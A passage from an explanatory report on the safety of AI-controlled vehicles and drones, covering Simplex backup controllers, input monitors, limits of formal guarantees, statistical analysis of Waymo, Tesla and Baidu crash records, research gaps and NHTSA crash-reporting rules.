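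For a machine with more complicated motion, engineers have to prove that a permitted command exists in every safe state. Li and colleagues show that this amounts to checking an inequality over a whole region, which is the kind of problem α,β-CROWN solves. The competition's problems of this type describe the state with two to six numbers. Finding a suitable h is often harder than checking it. Samari, Abate and colleagues point out in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) that failing to find one doesn't show whether the system is safe.

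### Backup controllers

The Simplex design, which dates from the 1990s, goes further and switches controllers. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine while a monitor watches the state. If the state comes too close to danger, the monitor hands control to a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified. To show that the design is safe, engineers prove that the backup can keep the machine safe when it starts from any state in a certain set, and that the monitor always switches before the machine leaves that set. The proof does not depend on the high-performance controller, so that controller can have billions of parameters and never undergo verification. For this reason, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends the design for machines that use large vision-language models.

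The switching rule for a car follows from its stopping distance. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, the backup brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the brakes take half a second to respond. The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres before slowing and 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 metres while braking, so the backup must act before the gap falls to about 43 metres. If the monitor checks the gap ten times a second, the car can travel another 2 metres between checks. Adding those 2 metres and a possible perception error of, say, 1.8 metres gives a careful threshold of about 47 metres.

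A monitor that waits until danger is obvious can intervene too late to prevent a collision. At 35 metres the car may look safe, but it will hit the obstacle at 36 km/h even if the backup brakes as hard as possible. Kresse and colleagues make the same point about repairing controllers, since the command that needs changing may come many steps before the collision.

The rule also limits how fast a car may drive. At 116 km/h, the speed of the Xiaomi before the crash near Tongling, the threshold would be about 103 metres, slightly more than the 100 metres that a common type of camera system can cover on a motorway. If perception is reliable only up to 60 metres, the backup can stop the car in time only at speeds up to 86 km/h. A Simplex design following this rule would have to slow the car to that speed even on an empty road, because the monitor could not confirm that the road beyond 60 metres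 was clear.

The backup also has drawbacks. A cautious threshold makes the car brake in harmless situations, which risks a rear-end collision. Uber suppressed its emergency braking because of this risk. Returning control to the learned controller too soon can make the two controllers alternate, and the 2022 tests of hybrid controllers showed that badly timed switching can itself cause failures. Designers therefore usually set a larger gap for returning control to the learned controller than for taking it away.

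The Volvo that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, something close to a backup controller, but Uber had switched it off. That system had its own radar, which is valuable because a backup that relies on the learned perception system is subject to the same errors. If the perception system wrongly classifies the road as empty, the monitor calculates that the gap is safe and never switches to the backup.

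### Tests on real aircraft

The US Air Force has used the same principle to protect human pilots since 2014, when it began fitting F-16 fighters with a system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't react, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it into a climb, then returns control. It waits until the last moment to avoid interfering with deliberate low flying. By 2019 the Air Force had credited it with saving at least seven pilots, several of whom had lost consciousness. The backup would work the same way if the untrusted controller were a neural network instead of a person.

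Fisac, Akametalu, Zeilinger and colleagues (2019), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, tested a learned controller with a backup on a real quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. The drone learned to fly by reinforcement learning, which normally involves many crashes. A safety controller took over whenever the drone reached the edge of the region from which it could still recover. The drone learned a suitable controller without crashing, even though the researchers based their safety analysis on a very simple model that treated it as a single point with mass.

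They then subjected the flying drone to a strong disturbance that the model did not include. The software had been comparing the drone's actual motion with the model's predictions. When the two no longer agreed, it reduced the region it classified as safe, and the drone moved away from the danger. This is good evidence that the design can work on hardware, but it comes from a single small aircraft in a laboratory. The drone also had accurate measurements of its own position, but a car in traffic doesn't have such accurate measurements of where the people around it are.

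### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A backup controller that relies on distance is useful only if the distance measurement is correct, so engineers also want a monitor that detects inputs unlike the perception system's training data. Ranjbar and colleagues divide such monitors into three types. A reconstruction monitor compresses and rebuilds each input with a network trained on normal data, and a poor copy suggests that the input is unusual. A prediction monitor forecasts the next input and compares the forecast with the actual input. A confidence monitor uses the perception network's own confidence estimate. This takes the least computation but is risky, because networks can assign high confidence to wrong outputs when inputs are unfamiliar.

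INDRA, a reconstruction monitor described by Ranjbar and colleagues, checks the messages on a car's internal network for intrusions. It detected more than 80 percent of attacks of many types, with false alarms in fewer than 1 percent of cases. These rates are impressive for a research tool but not good enough for controlling the brakes. A monitor that checked ten inputs a second with a 1 percent false alarm rate would raise 360 false alarms an hour, and it would still miss up to one attack in five. A monitor for camera images is harder to build because they vary far more than the messages inside a car. Tesla's software for detecting a degraded camera view has the same purpose, but NHTSA found that it failed to recognise common conditions such as glare.

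Conformal prediction can set the alarm threshold. If engineers choose the 99th percentile of the scores from normal drives, at most about 1 percent of future normal drives will trigger an alarm. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the system will catch unfamiliar inputs, because the recorded drives contain none.

The response to an alarm also matters. Zheng and colleagues propose that a perception system should report "unknown" when its assumptions no longer hold, rather than present its best guess as fact. The rest of the software can then treat the area as possibly occupied and slow the car down. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber's software predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was.

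### Does a guarantee hold outside the model?

The main objection to all these methods is that a proof applies to a model of the machine, not the machine itself. Samari and colleagues, who work on formal guarantees, write that accurate models are often unavailable and that existing ones tend to be either too simple or too complex to use. The crosswind proof fails if the wind can change by 1.5 units per step instead of 1, because the four terms then add up to 3.5 and the car may leave the road. The threshold of 43 metres assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3, it needs about 77 metres.

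Engineers can make a guarantee cover more conditions by using a more pessimistic model. If they assume that roads are always wet, the guarantee also holds on dry roads, but the car then keeps longer gaps than it needs and other drivers cut in. If the model were pessimistic enough to include black ice, the car would hardly be able to move.

A better approach is to check the assumptions while the machine is running, as the drone did when the disturbance did not match its model. A car can estimate its tyres' grip from how the wheels respond and raise the threshold when the road is slippery. However, this works only for quantities the car measures in time, and it may not detect a patch of ice until it is driving on it.

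Some researchers derive guarantees directly from recorded data, without a model. Their methods also need assumptions, such as a limit on how quickly the safety margin can change between similar states. If the margin changes by at most 2 units per metre, and every possible position lies within 5 centimetres of a tested one, then a margin above 0.1 at all the tested positions rules out a failure between them. The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state. Testing every 10 centimetres over 10 metres takes 100 tests for one quantity, but six quantities with 100 test values each take a trillion. The assumed limit on the rate of change may also be wrong, and it fails when a perception network suddenly stops detecting a pedestrian.

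The objection is therefore correct, but it also applies to simulation, and a proof's assumptions are explicit. From the guarantee "The car never leaves the road if the wind changes by at most 1 and the sensor error stays below 0.25", engineers know which two quantities to measure. They can't get a comparable list from a million successful simulated drives. For the parts of a car that work with distances and speeds, engineers can measure such quantities and build a backup controller that deserves considerable trust.

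A backup controller that is proven to work correctly can still cause harm if its designers were wrong about what counts as safe. Stopping is a good backup when there is an obstacle ahead, but a delivery drone that stops and hovers is safe only until its battery runs low, and a car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than before. When a woman was trapped under a Cruise car in San Francisco, the car carried out a manoeuvre that its designers had chosen as the safe response to a collision, so a proof that it would always complete that manoeuvre correctly would not have helped her.

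## What miles driven can prove

Unlike a simulation or a proof, a record of driving on public roads needs no model, because the car, the weather and the other drivers are real. But fatal crashes are rare, so even a dangerous fleet can drive for a long time without one.

### How many miles a rare event needs

Suppose a fleet's crashes kill an average of F people per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−F × n). That chance falls to 5 percent when F × n reaches 3. So if a fleet drives n miles without a death, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is below about 3/n per mile.

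Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, applied this to the American death rate of 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles:

miles needed = 3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

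The current rate gives a similar answer. For 2025, NHTSA (2026) estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which requires 272 million miles. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports that the rate fell to 1.02 in the first half of 2026, which raises the requirement to 294 million. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* puts the rate for the same six months at 1.12. The human rate depends on which deaths are counted, and the council includes some that NHTSA leaves out, such as those more than 30 days after the crash.

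All these calculations assume that the fleet has caused no deaths. With one death, a fleet needs 435 million miles to show that its rate is below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and with two it needs 578 million.

Showing a modest improvement takes much longer. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is 20 percent below the human rate. On average, a billion miles would bring about 11 deaths at the human rate and about 9 at the fleet's rate. Such counts typically vary by about 3 by chance, so nobody could tell the two rates apart. The gap grows in proportion to the miles, but the random variation grows only with their square root. At 5 billion miles, the expected deaths are 54 and 43, and a test at 95 percent confidence would detect the difference about half the time. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an 80 percent chance of detecting it requires 11 billion miles. Waymo added about 51 million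 driverless miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace 11 billion would take more than 50 years.

A large improvement is far easier to show. A fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would average 1.3 deaths over 578 million miles, and would have an 87 percent chance of two or fewer, few enough to pass the test. Waymo could drive that far in about a year and a half at its current pace.

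Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies cannot prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. That conclusion still holds for any new company. Waymo has collected most of its evidence while carrying passengers, so the public faced the risk before anyone could measure it.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo's September 2026 figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injury or death.

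Waymo publishes percentages and differences, from which the counts can be calculated. A reduction of 55 serious crashes, or 94.8 percent, implies that human drivers would have had 55/0.948 = 58 and that Waymo had 3. The city figures are consistent with two of those three being in the San Francisco area and one in Phoenix. The intervals below account for chance in Waymo's count but treat the human prediction as exact.

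| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Predicted for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |

These differences are much too large to be luck. They would disappear only if Waymo's prediction for human drivers were nearly five times too high for injury crashes and more than six times too high for serious ones. The remaining doubt is therefore about how Waymo calculates that prediction.

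The percentage reduction in serious crashes is still fragile, because a few crashes can change it. In Waymo's figures to December 2025, its cars had about 3 serious crashes, compared with 38 predicted for human drivers, a reduction of 92 percent. The reduction then rose to 95 percent because the cars drove further without another serious crash. The count may also lag, since Waymo marks a crash's status as unknown until it obtains the police report.

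Two crashes after June could add to the count. In July a car in Los Angeles hit a woman pushing a cart, swerved into oncoming traffic and hit a Waymo, according to Waymo's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). In November a truck hit a Waymo waiting at a light in Phoenix. Waymo put the truck's speed at over 80 mph in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, and police said one person had life-threatening injuries. If police reports class both crashes as serious, Waymo's total rises from 3 to 5, which is 91 percent below the same 58.

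There have been too few fatal crashes to judge safety from them alone. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, and it does not list fatal crashes separately. People have died in crashes involving its driverless cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck and killed him.

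Human drivers in Waymo's first four cities would be expected to have about 6 fatal crashes over 271 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous would have two or fewer about 6 percent of the time, and three or fewer about 15 percent of the time. Waymo is probably safer than human drivers on this measure too, but its record does not yet establish that, even if these two crashes were its only fatal ones.

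### How to build a human benchmark

Waymo's researchers describe their method in peer-reviewed papers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles and found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Outsiders can repeat the calculation using the crash lists and mileage by location that Waymo publishes, but they cannot independently check the mileage.

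The human benchmark has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because Waymo counts each of its own cars that crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That comes to 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Using the first figure would understate the human crash rate by more than 40 percent.

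Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets because it has driven too few freeway miles, so its results cannot show whether its cars are safe on freeways. By November 2026, California had barred its driverless taxis from freeways and the company had suspended freeway driving everywhere, according to CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*. Within each city, Waymo weights the human crash rate by where its own cars drive. Dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so this weighting raises the human benchmark for a taxi service that works mostly downtown.

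People fail to report many crashes, but robotaxi companies must report even minor ones. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Waymo corrects for this by dividing the police-reported rate for human drivers by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Without the correction, the number of injury crashes predicted for human drivers falls from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes falls from 82 to 74 percent. The correction uses a national average, and reporting habits may differ between cities. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious crashes or crashes that deploy airbags.

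Waymo's cars are also newer than most cars on the road, with better brakes and crash protection. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re tested how much this matters in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90 percent fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Vehicle age therefore seems to explain little of the difference.

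Nobody has adjusted the benchmark for time of day, because public data on human mileage are annual averages. Human crash rates are higher late at night. If Waymo's cars do an unusually large share of their driving then, as taxis may, the benchmark is too low and understates Waymo's advantage.

Empty cars, by contrast, bias the result in Waymo's favor, because a robotaxi often drives to its next customer with nobody inside to be hurt, while a human-driven car always has a driver. Yet airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is just as large as its reduction in injury crashes. Even if filling the empty cars doubled Waymo's injury crashes, it would still have 64 percent fewer than human drivers.

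Finally, the comparison does not depend on who was at fault. Waymo counts a crash against its cars even if another driver ran into one at a red light, and the human benchmark works the same way. This avoids arguments over blame and includes crashes that a car provokes by braking unexpectedly. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is smallest for rear-end collisions, with 88 against a predicted 169, compared with 15 against a predicted 404 at junctions. Other drivers can still hit a Waymo from behind however well it drives, so its total could never fall to zero in traffic shared with human drivers.

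### The insurers' study

The most useful check on Waymo's figures comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal, compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to December 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans. It excludes freeways but does not use Waymo's weighting by location or correction for under-reporting.

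Instead, they read the description of each robotaxi crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, or all three discussed the case. They counted doubtful cases against the robotaxis. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68 percent fewer, with an uncertainty interval of 60 to 75 percent.

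Counting every reported crash would have given the opposite result. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes on public roads in those years, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83 percent above the human rate. But most were scrapes that no ordinary driver would report. An early comparison by Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University and former adviser to NHTSA, has the same problem because it used company reports that include very minor contacts. It found that robotaxis in California crashed more often per mile than human drivers. She was right to question the industry's claims when the fleets had driven only a few million miles, but later evidence suggests that robotaxis crash less often than human drivers.

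The weakness of the insurers' method is that it relies on judgement. Teoh and colleagues rejected 308 of the 372 reports as too minor, and the descriptions were often vague or partly redacted. But Waymo would need 203 crashes to match the human rate, which would mean the researchers had wrongly rejected 139 of those 308 reports, and that is unlikely. Counting only the 25 cases they felt sure of would put Waymo's crash rate 88 percent below the human rate.

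The rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but that figure comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. Two crashes are compatible with any true rate from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles, so the study cannot show whether Waymo was better or worse than human drivers there. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its own figures show 84 percent fewer injury crashes.

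The choice of benchmark matters a great deal in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues give a human rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for the whole urban area, which includes Oakland and other places where Waymo was not operating. Waymo's benchmark for the Bay Area is 6.71, more than five times as high. Correcting for under-reporting explains a factor of about 1.5, and much of the rest probably comes from weighting the benchmark towards the dense city centre. Streetsblog USA (2026) adds that inconsistent police reporting may explain Waymo's small advantage in San Francisco. The human mileage data are also doubtful, since the official figure for the area jumped by more than a quarter in 2024.

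A comparison that deliberately disadvantages Waymo in every way gives a lower limit for its safety advantage. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles across all its cities, including crashes with very minor injuries. The insurers' study reports 1.49 for human drivers, with no correction for under-reporting or location. By these figures, Waymo has 55 percent fewer injury crashes. The true reduction is probably much larger, though its exact size depends on choices about which experts can reasonably disagree.

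The study does not confirm every part of Waymo's record. In it, Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19 percent above that of human drivers, but the interval runs from 62 percent lower to more than three times as high. Waymo's larger dataset has 9 cyclist injury crashes against a predicted 65. The two research groups are also not entirely independent. Teoh and Kidd helped Waymo's researchers write a checklist for such comparisons, and both groups use Waymo's count of its miles.

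### Average drivers and careful ones

The average crash rate for human drivers includes crashes by people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA calls this benchmark far too low, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a robotaxi safe. Waymo replies that the average is the right standard for measuring the effect of replacing existing traffic with its cars. A rate for sober, attentive drivers would also be hard to calculate, since nobody records how many miles they drive.

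A rough estimate suggests that Waymo also outperforms sober and attentive drivers, though this is much less certain than the comparison with the average driver. In the data that Kalra and Paddock used, alcohol played a part in 41 percent of fatal crashes, distraction in 10 percent and fatigue in 2.5 percent. If the same shares apply to serious crashes, the three factors never overlap, and excluding such driving removes hardly any miles, the prediction for human drivers falls from 58 serious crashes to 27. Waymo's 3 would still be 89 percent fewer, with an interval from about 67 to 98 percent.

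Koopman has argued that a good average safety record does not excuse careless driving in a particular situation, and that robotaxis could reduce total harm while shifting more of it onto vulnerable people. Waymo's figures show no such shift towards pedestrians, with 7 pedestrian injury crashes compared with about 93 predicted. But the figures do not separate children from adults, so they cannot be used to answer NHTSA's question about caution near schools.

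Crash statistics also miss dangers that have not yet led to a crash. Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses without hitting anyone, so this did not raise the company's crash rate. A human driver could lose their licence for doing the same, even without an accident. Police citations, near misses and blocked ambulances therefore need separate attention, however low the crash rate falls.

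The choice of which results to feature can also mislead. In June 2025 Waymo refocused its public page on the most severe outcomes. Injuries matter more than minor damage, and the figures on minor crashes can still be downloaded, but most readers now see only the outcomes that Waymo considers most relevant.

### New software, old miles

The formula 3/n assumes a constant rate over all n miles. Waymo's 271 million miles span many software versions, several generations of sensors and a growing number of cities. No car now on the road has driven more than a small part of that distance with its current software.

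Suppose each version ran for a month at Waymo's pace in the spring of 2026, or about 17 million miles. A version with the company's average crash rate would have about 11 injury crashes. One twice as dangerous would have about 23, and engineers would probably notice. One that was 20 percent worse would have about 14, a difference that could easily be chance. Serious crashes happen about once every five months at the average rate, so their rate could double for a month without a single one occurring.

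Waymo answers that dividing the miles into small periods would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that recent miles dominate the total anyway because the fleet has grown so fast. It also points out that studies of automatic emergency braking routinely combine several manufacturers' systems. Combining the miles is reasonable for finding out whether the technology has helped so far. But old miles are evidence about the software a passenger rides with today only to the extent that it behaves like earlier versions.

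Miles driven on earlier software versions are usually good evidence about a new one. If a company has released many versions without a rise in injuries, that is some evidence that it develops and checks its software well. But an ordinary update introduced the school-bus fault of August 2025, and the construction-zone remedy reached the last of Waymo's driverless cars on 29 June 2026, one day before the published data end. Almost all the published miles therefore come from cars without that remedy. Each new version needs its own tests before release, and the road record can later help show whether those tests worked.

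### Tesla and the Chinese companies

Tesla's best-known safety figures measure the software and an attentive human driver together. In November 2025 the company claimed that cars using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) travelled about 5 million miles between major collisions, roughly seven times the figure of about 700,000 for the average American driver. Drivers choose when to switch the system on, and if they prefer easy roads and good weather, where people also crash less, the comparison overstates the software's benefit. Tesla's cars are also newer than average, and the company has not published data detailed enough for outsiders to adjust for these differences.

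Tesla's driverless cars have not yet driven far enough to show whether they have fewer serious crashes than human drivers. By the end of September 2026, they had driven about 2 million miles without a supervisor. Human drivers would have 0.3 serious crashes over that distance at Waymo's benchmark rate for Austin, so even a perfect record would be no evidence that Tesla's cars are safer. The distance is long enough to provide some evidence about injuries, because human drivers would have about 6.5 injury crashes. If Tesla's cars had two or fewer, they would probably be safer than average. To check, researchers would need Tesla to state which crashes happened without a supervisor and how far the unsupervised cars had driven in each city.

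By early 2026 Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin, most of them with an employee on board to supervise. Critics divided these by an estimated 800,000 miles and concluded that the cars crashed several times as often as people. Like early comparisons of Waymo with human drivers, this one is flawed because it counts minor contacts for the robotaxis but only the crashes that people bother to report for human drivers. Tesla had also withheld the crash descriptions that researchers would need to exclude minor contacts, so neither its supporters nor its critics can calculate a fair rate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a similar problem with other American companies, which report their crashes but not their driverless mileage.

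Chinese companies' mileage is easier to find than their crash data. Baidu had logged roughly 137 million fully driverless miles by May 2026, half as many as Waymo. In late 2025 Baidu said its cars averaged one airbag deployment for about every 10 million kilometres, or 0.16 per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.05 if only airbags in its own cars count and 0.29 if those in any vehicle do, so Baidu's rate could be better or worse depending on what it includes. China has no public list of robotaxi crashes like the one NHTSA keeps, so outsiders cannot build a human benchmark for Baidu or check its claim.

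## How much research there is, and what holds it back

Yasser Shoukry called the safety of AI-controlled systems "still an under-studied problem" in the abstract of a National Science Foundation grant, and grant applicants have reason to present their subject as neglected. He contrasted this with an "explosion" in the use of AI in physical systems, so he was comparing research with deployment. "Under-studied" could also mean that there are few papers in total, that they make up a small share of AI research, or that they miss the most important questions. The claim is better supported in some of these senses than in others.

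### Counting the papers

Researchers published about 30,000 articles on AI safety between 2017 and 2022, and annual output roughly quadrupled over that period, according to *The state of global AI safety research* from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. The total excludes articles published only in Chinese and unpublished company research.

Many of these articles probably have nothing to do with machines that move. The themes ETO picks out include data poisoning (tampering with training data), algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning. Another theme, detecting inputs unlike the training data, does matter for a car driving in fog. ETO's *How we define AI safety* says the field has no accepted definition, so ETO wrote its own and trained a model to find articles that fit it. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, a later edition of the count, calls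 the definition very broad and warns that the model sometimes includes articles that don't belong.

The ETO totals therefore do not show how many papers concern cars, drones or city systems. Automated driving is not under-studied in absolute terms. Signs of a large literature include a yearly competition for neural network verifiers and a whole survey on the differences between simulated and real driving tests. Drones and city infrastructure are more plausibly under-studied. Experiments with learned drone controllers mostly take place in laboratories, and studies of learned traffic signals mostly measure how much delay they save in a simulator. This judgement is based on the kinds of study available, not on a count of papers.

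Safety is a small but growing share of AI research. ETO puts it at 2 percent, which implies about 1.5 million AI articles in the same six years. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers every paper accepted from 2019 to 2026 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences. It classes 2,328 of them, or 4.2 percent, as safety papers, and their share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, so some will be misclassified. The count also leaves out conferences on software testing, control and verification, where much of the work on physical systems appears. Nobody has established what share would be enough, so neither figure shows that safety gets too little attention.

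Research has grown slowly compared with deployment, the comparison Shoukry made. Waymo's paid rides grew tenfold in less than two years, while safety articles took five years to grow fourfold. But growth rates are a crude test, because a good method for detecting sun glare is as useful in a million cars as in a thousand. A more informative test is whether companies put systems on the road before anyone has published answers to the safety questions they raise, and they often do. Millions of Teslas were already running software meant to detect a blinded camera when NHTSA began to investigate whether it worked. According to the National Academies, the academic literature, standards and engineering practice offer little on how to evaluate learned components once they are part of a working system. By that test, Shoukry's claim was fair in 2019 and is still largely true.

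### The questions without good answers

The National Academies report, which describes the field as of the end of 2024, lists ten research gaps. The examples in the table do not come from the report.

| What researchers still need | Example |
|---|---|
| Tools for specifying and collecting training data | Deciding how many foggy nights a pedestrian detector must have seen |
| Public benchmark data sets for safety-critical tasks | A shared set of driving scenes graded by how much harm a mistake would do |
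| Learning methods that cope with changing conditions | A network trained in Phoenix that still works in San Francisco's fog |
| Ways to prevent or detect shortcuts in learning | Noticing that a network recognises cyclists by the cycle lane |
| Explanations that scale to large systems | Tracing a missed pedestrian to particular training images |
| Ways to express uncertainty about complex predictions | Stating the possible paths of ten road users at once |
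| Ways to check that such uncertainty is accurate | Confirming that paths rated 90 percent likely occur 90 percent of the time |
| Verification of much larger networks, and alternatives to it | Proving something useful about a network that drives from camera images |
| Evaluation of whole systems throughout their lives | Predicting how a software update will change a car's behaviour |
| Measures for specific tasks and situations | Counting violations per school bus encountered, not crashes per mile |

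The gap in data tools follows from how engineers build learned components. In a conventional design, each component has a written specification that testers can check it against. The National Academies explain that for a learned component, the training examples are the specification. If a self-driving car's training examples include no flooded roads, nobody has specified what the car should do when it reaches one, and the omission is easy to overlook among millions of images.

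The most serious gap for public safety is probably in evaluating whole systems. A National Academies report distinguishes reliability under expected conditions, robustness when conditions differ slightly from those in training, and resilience, the ability to cope with or recover from the unexpected. Machine learning researchers have concentrated on the reliability of single components and recently begun to work on their robustness, but resilience is "largely unaddressed". The report calls the evaluation of complete systems in their real surroundings "largely a green field".

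This judgement is now somewhat too harsh for cars. Waymo's researchers and the insurers' institute have both compared the crash rate of complete robotaxis with that of human drivers. However, crash rates describe what has already happened, and companies need to know before a release whether new software will, say, drive past school buses. The judgement also can only cover public knowledge, so some topics that look under-studied may have been studied privately. Waymo or Tesla, for example, may have good unpublished methods. These could make their cars safer, but regulators and outside researchers cannot check them, and makers of drones or traffic signals cannot learn from them.

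### Why the gaps persist

Research is limited partly because driving companies seldom release their networks, which leaves academics with few systems to study. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia and colleagues, 2020) analysed 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware, two driving programs whose code is public. Neither is the software in a Waymo or a Tesla. The shortage is just as clear among smaller controllers, since most of the AI models that Yusuf and Gaaloul examined shared one standard wrapper. Baidu itself publishes Apollo, and Waymo releases driving recordings and crash lists, but outsiders still cannot run the current software of either company's robotaxis.

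Public benchmarks are also scarce. ImageNet gave vision researchers a common target and helped produce the methods that now dominate the field. For safety-critical uses, the National Academies found few public data sets, covering very few applications. Driving has more data than most, with several large public collections of recordings, but the usual tests on them measure how accurately a program detects objects, without considering the consequences of missing one. The National Academies' report recommends data sets divided into scenarios, each with an estimate of how severe the harm could be. These would support reinforcement learning and the detection of unfamiliar inputs as well as ordinary recognition.

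A third cause is that machine learning benchmarks reward average accuracy, while safety engineers have to plan for bad conditions. Suppose network A misses 10 of every 100,000 pedestrians in clear weather and 1,000 in fog, while network B misses 30 in clear weather and 100 in fog. If 1 percent of the pedestrians in a benchmark appear in fog, A misses about 20 in 100,000 overall and B about 31, so a researcher who submits B will lose to one who submits A. If the cars then move to a city where 10 percent of pedestrians appear in fog, A misses 109 in 100,000 and B only 37. An engineer who does not know in advance how foggy it will be should choose B.

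The National Academies suggest training networks to keep risk below a tolerable level for every plausible mix of scenarios. They concede that a single network trained this way may be too cautious to perform well, and they expect better results from systems that combine several models or switch between them as conditions change. Researchers would then have to test the switching too, because badly timed switches can cause failures.

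Physical experiments are expensive, which pushes researchers toward simulation. Collecting data safely may require a special test range, and a failed test can destroy the machine, as happened with Amazon's drones in Oregon. Cost probably also helps explain why the track and flight experiments described earlier were so small. Some questions would be hard to study even with more money. To show that a network has learned the real cause of something rather than a coincidence, researchers often need to change one condition and hold the rest fixed, which the National Academies note may be difficult in safety-critical settings. For example, researchers can't send children into traffic to find out which feature of a child a network responds to.

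The last explanation, that money and careers follow new capabilities, is plausible but has the weakest evidence. Public agencies have funded work in the field. The research portal that hosts Shoukry's abstract lists it among 803 National Science Foundation projects on cyber-physical systems, though it is unclear how many of these concern learned controllers. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called Assured Autonomy, which the National Academies credit with a pivotal role in verification. The rising share of safety papers at the main conferences is also some evidence that researchers can build a career on safety. The incentive problem may be narrower, in that it favours benchmark work over long-term studies of complete machines. Researchers can produce a new score on a shared benchmark in months with a computer, but studying how a complete machine behaves over years of service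 requires a fleet, and the companies that own fleets decide who sees the data.

### What companies must report after a crash

In the United States, crash reports are the largest public source on how automated cars fail in service. NHTSA has required certain companies to file them since 2021. The latest version of its order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to carmakers, equipment makers and robotaxi operators that the agency names individually, and not to car owners, dealers or governments. The order covered 106 companies in May 2026. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

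A company must report a crash on a public road if the automation was on at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it, and the crash had one of these results.

| Result of the crash | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within five days | Within five days |
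| Vehicle towed away, none of the above | No report | Within five days |
| Only property damage, over $1,000 | No report | By the middle of the next month |
| Only property damage, $1,000 or less, where the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | No report | By the middle of the next month |
| Only property damage, $1,000 or less, where another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

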